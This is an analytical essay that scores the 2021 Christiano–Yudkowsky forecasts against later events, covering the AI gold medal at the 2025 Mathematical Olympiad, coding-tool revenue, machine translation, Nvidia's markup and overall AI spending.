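Yudkowsky and Christiano each complained that the other could explain anything once it had happened. In the transcript of their discussion, Christiano says that any predictions drawn from Yudkowsky's views about 2015 to 2020 were much more wrong than right. Yudkowsky thought those years had gone even further in his direction than he had expected. Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology, on the condition that if Yudkowsky didn't make a forecast, there would be "no saying in retrospect that reality proved you right".

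Both men expected most trends to continue in the short run, so they struggled to find bets. They found one question on which they clearly disagreed and that would be settled within a few years. They also made claims about coding, translation, computer chips and investment that were specific enough for others to check.

### A gold medal in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants must write full proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025) note in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that about 8% of contestants win gold. That usually takes five solved problems, though four are enough in some years.

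Christiano, who competed in the olympiad in 2008, initially thought in November 2021 that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. He put the chance of one at about 1% in 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. He then looked up recent problems and medal thresholds, saw that four solutions were enough for gold more often than he remembered, and raised his estimate to 8%. He kept 4% for an AI solving the single hardest problem.

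Yudkowsky put the probability of a gold medal at 16% or higher. He suspected that theorem-proving programs lacked just one enabling trick, as Go programs had before AlphaGo, and that somebody might already have published it. The forecast on the site Metaculus was about 8%, the same as Christiano's, and its median date for a gold medal was 2039.

Under the terms in Christiano's (2022) *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI had to exist before the contest, keep to the contestants' time limits and win gold in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

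In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the details in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). Both models solved the first five problems without tools or internet access. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers.

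Neither model solved problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. An obvious arrangement takes 4,048 tiles and the best takes 2,112. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), no language model found even the right number, let alone a proof.

Christiano had fixed a rule for which problem counted as the hardest. It would be problem 6, unless that was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). In either case, problem 3 would count instead. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and no AI solved it.

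In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems solved four problems, including problem 6, which only five of the human contestants solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under the rule problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the systems did not solve it. They also took up to three days on some problems, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, so they would probably have missed the time limit whichever problem counted as hardest. The event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance never happened, though in 2024 an AI did solve what most people would have called the hardest problem.

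Yudkowsky won on the forecast about an AI getting gold at the International Math Olympiad. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the result, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the betting site Manifold. A reader of his original post later reported that the question had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it. Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not very clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem.

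Christiano's comment also attributes most of his error to unexpectedly fast progress. Public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, meaning that he had given only about a 10% chance to anything faster. He attributed the rest to people's tendency to overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are, and to Yudkowsky having chosen the question on which they disagreed most.

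### How far the medal should move anyone

Suppose an observer in 2021 thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be the better forecaster. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the medal doubles the odds on Yudkowsky from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a 67% probability. Someone who began at 20% should end at 33%.

If no AI had won, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, and the neutral observer would have ended up 52% confident in him. Christiano also gave the stakes in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit if an AI won, and Christiano an eighth of a bit if none did. Christiano invited him to name a figure higher than 16% and gain more if he was right, but Yudkowsky did not raise his figure.

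Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2.0 and 2.3, so he was prepared to update about as much as the neutral observer.

At these odds, one question that turned out Yudkowsky's way counts for a factor of two in his favor, and about eight that turned out Christiano's way would cancel it. Christiano had imagined about eight such bets, but he and Yudkowsky agreed on only one.

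In the transcript by Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had already conceded a "Bayes point", a small amount of credit for a better forecast, over the Atari program EfficientZero. The program's gain had turned out smaller than he first thought, and DeepMind had published similar work right after they discussed it, so the outsiders had not really pulled ahead. Yudkowsky said he would expect this even in a world of sudden progress, with Christiano winning a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky winning back more once every year or two. That position is reasonable, but it means nobody can judge it from one medal.

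The medal is also better evidence about dates than about jumps. DeepMind's 2024 systems scored 28 points, one short of gold that year, so the 2025 models improved on them by a single problem. Epoch AI argues that the five solved problems required no new ability. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which go from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for the most brutal:

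| Problem | Chen's rating |
|---|---|
| The five that AI solved in 2025 | 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25 |
| The hardest that Google's model had solved by May 2025, from an American contest | 30 |
| The hardest that DeepMind's specialised systems solved in 2024 | 40 |
| Problem 6 in 2025 | 50 |

Epoch AI sees progress in reliability, since each model could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical slip in any of the five. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, said the result had surprised even many researchers there. Still, anyone who followed these systems month by month saw steady improvement. In July 2021, outside forecasters' median date for an AI gold medal was 2043, and a year later it was 2029.

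Christiano said in 2022 that the answer to the question would be weak evidence about progress in crowded areas, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was little money in it. This fits what he had always said about small fields, but it fits poorly with his promise to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff by 20 points. Also, by 2025 language models were a huge industry, and the medal came from that industry's general methods, so the field that won was far more crowded than the one he had in mind.

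The bet tests only one part of the inadequacy argument, Yudkowsky's guess that the missing trick might already have been published. The main ingredients of reasoning models were public by March 2022, which fits that guess. But he offered it as one possibility among several, and his 16% forecast did not depend on it. One reader of the thread admitted losing track of which views had produced the disagreement.

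### Coding assistants

When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked in September 2021, OpenAI's Codex was a few weeks old and had almost no revenue. Christiano guessed that revenue from such tools would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced sharply in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He suggested a bet in which Christiano would take his own forecast and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else". Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would exceed a given figure, because only a big jump in value would surprise him.

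GitHub Copilot, which was built on Codex, went on sale in June 2022. The table starts Christiano's path at $10 million on that date. The other figures are yearly rates based on company announcements, except Cursor's latest, which is based on press reports. The Copilot figures are minimums because they assume that every paying user had the cheapest plan, at $100 a year.

| Date | Christiano's path | Actual products |
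|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $25 million | Copilot, at least $100 million |
| November 2025 | $105 million | Cursor, $1 billion; Claude Code, $1 billion |
| Early 2026 | $125 million | Claude Code, $2.5 billion; Cursor, about $2 billion; Copilot, at least $470 million |

By early 2026 these three products together were earning about $5 billion a year, forty times Christiano's figure. Some of that revenue is counted twice, because Cursor pays Anthropic and others for the models it uses. Even so, revenue had doubled about every five months instead of every twelve. OpenAI sells the current version of Codex mainly as part of ChatGPT subscriptions, so there is no comparable figure for Codex.

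Christiano was badly wrong about the amount, and Yudkowsky would have won his "anything else" bet. But he would have won it with almost any outcome, so winning would have earned him little credit.

Christiano did better at predicting the pattern of progress. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and a large effect on programmers' speed well before any overwhelmingly powerful AI. He also expected the tools' value to be modest compared with their development cost. Nobody spent a little and suddenly made a large profit, and Anthropic's accounts are consistent with his forecast. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported revenue of $17 billion from all products in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million.

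Individual products grew more abruptly than the market as a whole. Claude Code reached $1 billion a year in revenue about six months after its general release. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would look in a lightly regulated business like coding, which was a good guess. All of this is evidence about how fast AI would become useful, but it is weak evidence about whether investors had overlooked anything.

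### Translation

Their translation forecasts come closer to testing the inadequacy argument, because Yudkowsky thought translation specialists might indefinitely overlook what GPT-3 had already learned about language.

In November 2021 he asked Christiano what machine translation would be like in 2024. Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person could produce typing as fast as they could. He expected a boring method, in which somebody would train a big language model on data that included plenty of translated text, then finish with a smaller number of high-quality examples. He thought Google would probably have a reasonably large lead, though he also found it quite plausible that ten competent people could beat Google Translate by a wide margin.

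The quality of machine translation and the method behind it turned out much as Yudkowsky described, but Google did not keep a large lead. In the field's main annual competition in 2024, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. Yudkowsky was right that a general language model could beat systems built for translation. He was too pessimistic about how long this would take, since models good enough to do it were on sale within about three years of GPT-3.

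The specialists did lose to outsiders, but the outsiders came from the much larger neighbouring industry of language modelling, which Christiano had mentioned as a reason not to expect an unknown group to win. Whether the field looked neglected or crowded depended on whether one counted only the roughly 300 programmers in Yudkowsky's estimate or everyone training language models.

### Nvidia's markup

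Paul Christiano's worst forecast was about Nvidia. In September 2021 he said that its graphics chips sold for ten times their cost because no rival had caught up. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded like "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs", since competition was supposed to remove such profits. Christiano answered that rivals had had little to gain until then, because Nvidia had not sold many chips for uses other than games. He guessed that Nvidia's lead would not last, since Google had quickly caught up using chips of its own, and he expected computing to get cheaper as the markup shrank.

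| | Quarter to October 2021 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.1 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Net profit | $2.5 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 35% | 56% |

The 2026 figures come from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Net profit can include gains on Nvidia's investments in other companies, so gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, is a cleaner measure. It was about 65% in late 2021 and about 75% at the start of 2026, so the average product's price went from 2.9 times its cost to four times. The markup on the best AI chips is higher. In 2023, the investment bank Raymond James estimated that an H100, which sold for $25,000 or more, cost about $3,300 to make.

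Rivals have reduced Nvidia's market share more than its profit margin. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips made up a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up most of the rest. Nvidia's share of the chips that anyone can buy is higher, because Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out.

Christiano had also agreed to compare Nvidia's share price with that of TSMC, which manufactures its chips. He said he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%, but that he liked the bet even more for the next year. From then until the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own, so under their agreed rule he earns nothing from this.

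It would be a mistake to call this inadequacy, because Google, Amazon, AMD and many start-ups saw Nvidia's profits and spent heavily to win a share of them. The profits were hard to capture because a new chip takes years to design, programmers have built their software around CUDA since 2007, and every designer competes for capacity at the same few factories.

The case does count against Christiano's separate expectation that a leader in a rich and crowded business will soon lose its advantage. Nvidia has kept its margin for five years while the money at stake grew more than twentyfold. Five years would have given a company with a comparable lead in AI itself plenty of time to use it. Christiano did allow for this, telling Yudkowsky that it is hard to pull ahead when competitors are investing hundreds of billions, "though could still happen".

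Nvidia's share price also bears on whether investors were undervaluing AI, as Christiano thought they were in 2021. He had about 90% of his net worth in bets on AI, and had borrowed to hold a similar amount of ordinary investments. Although he trusted competition to find AI's profits, he was staking most of what he owned on other investors having missed some of them. Shares in AI companies then rose enormously. This is only weak evidence that their prices were inefficient, because a fair price for an uncertain technology can also rise eightfold, and Christiano picked the wrong company to bet against. But Yudkowsky himself least expects outsiders to know better than the market about large companies' shares, and a public argument that these shares were too cheap turned out well.

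### Trillions

In 2021 Christiano estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. He expected the total to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. Most of the money would come from investors hoping for future profits, but he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. He also expected Google and its peers to grow from about 1% of the American economy to between 10% and 20%. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected regulation to keep AI from earning that much.

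Spending is most of the way to the first trillion dollars. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's sales to data centres were about $430 billion a year, or 93% of its revenue. Early that year, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of about $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. The two figures overlap, since these companies are among Nvidia's largest customers. Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, according to Fortune. Much of this is for construction rather than research, but Christiano's forecast included new computing clusters.

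Revenue is much further behind. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were running at $68 billion a year, and even several companies of that size would not add up to $1 trillion. If there aren't enough customers, Christiano will have been right about the investment boom but wrong about the revenue expected to come with it.

He also said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Spending has not jumped that abruptly. The same four companies spent roughly $240 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, so their spending has been growing by 60% or 70% a year.

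Yudkowsky said he would lean towards Christiano's view if a single project spent $50 billion. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $17.6 billion, an annual rate of about $70 billion. Part of that pays for serving customers, so spending on a single project is close to Yudkowsky's threshold and may already have passed it.

Of these forecasts, this one bears most directly on the claim that money follows value, and so far it favours Christiano. Companies are spending far more on AI than they earn from it, the opposite of Yudkowsky's picture of investors acting too late. The spending is weaker evidence of how investors behave before anyone has shown them what to fund, because most of the money arrived after ChatGPT, which came out two and a half years after GPT-3. The day after he called the trillions prohibited, Yudkowsky also made his point about a decisive prototype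 outside the mainstream, which spending elsewhere cannot refute.

Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe from AI. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025.
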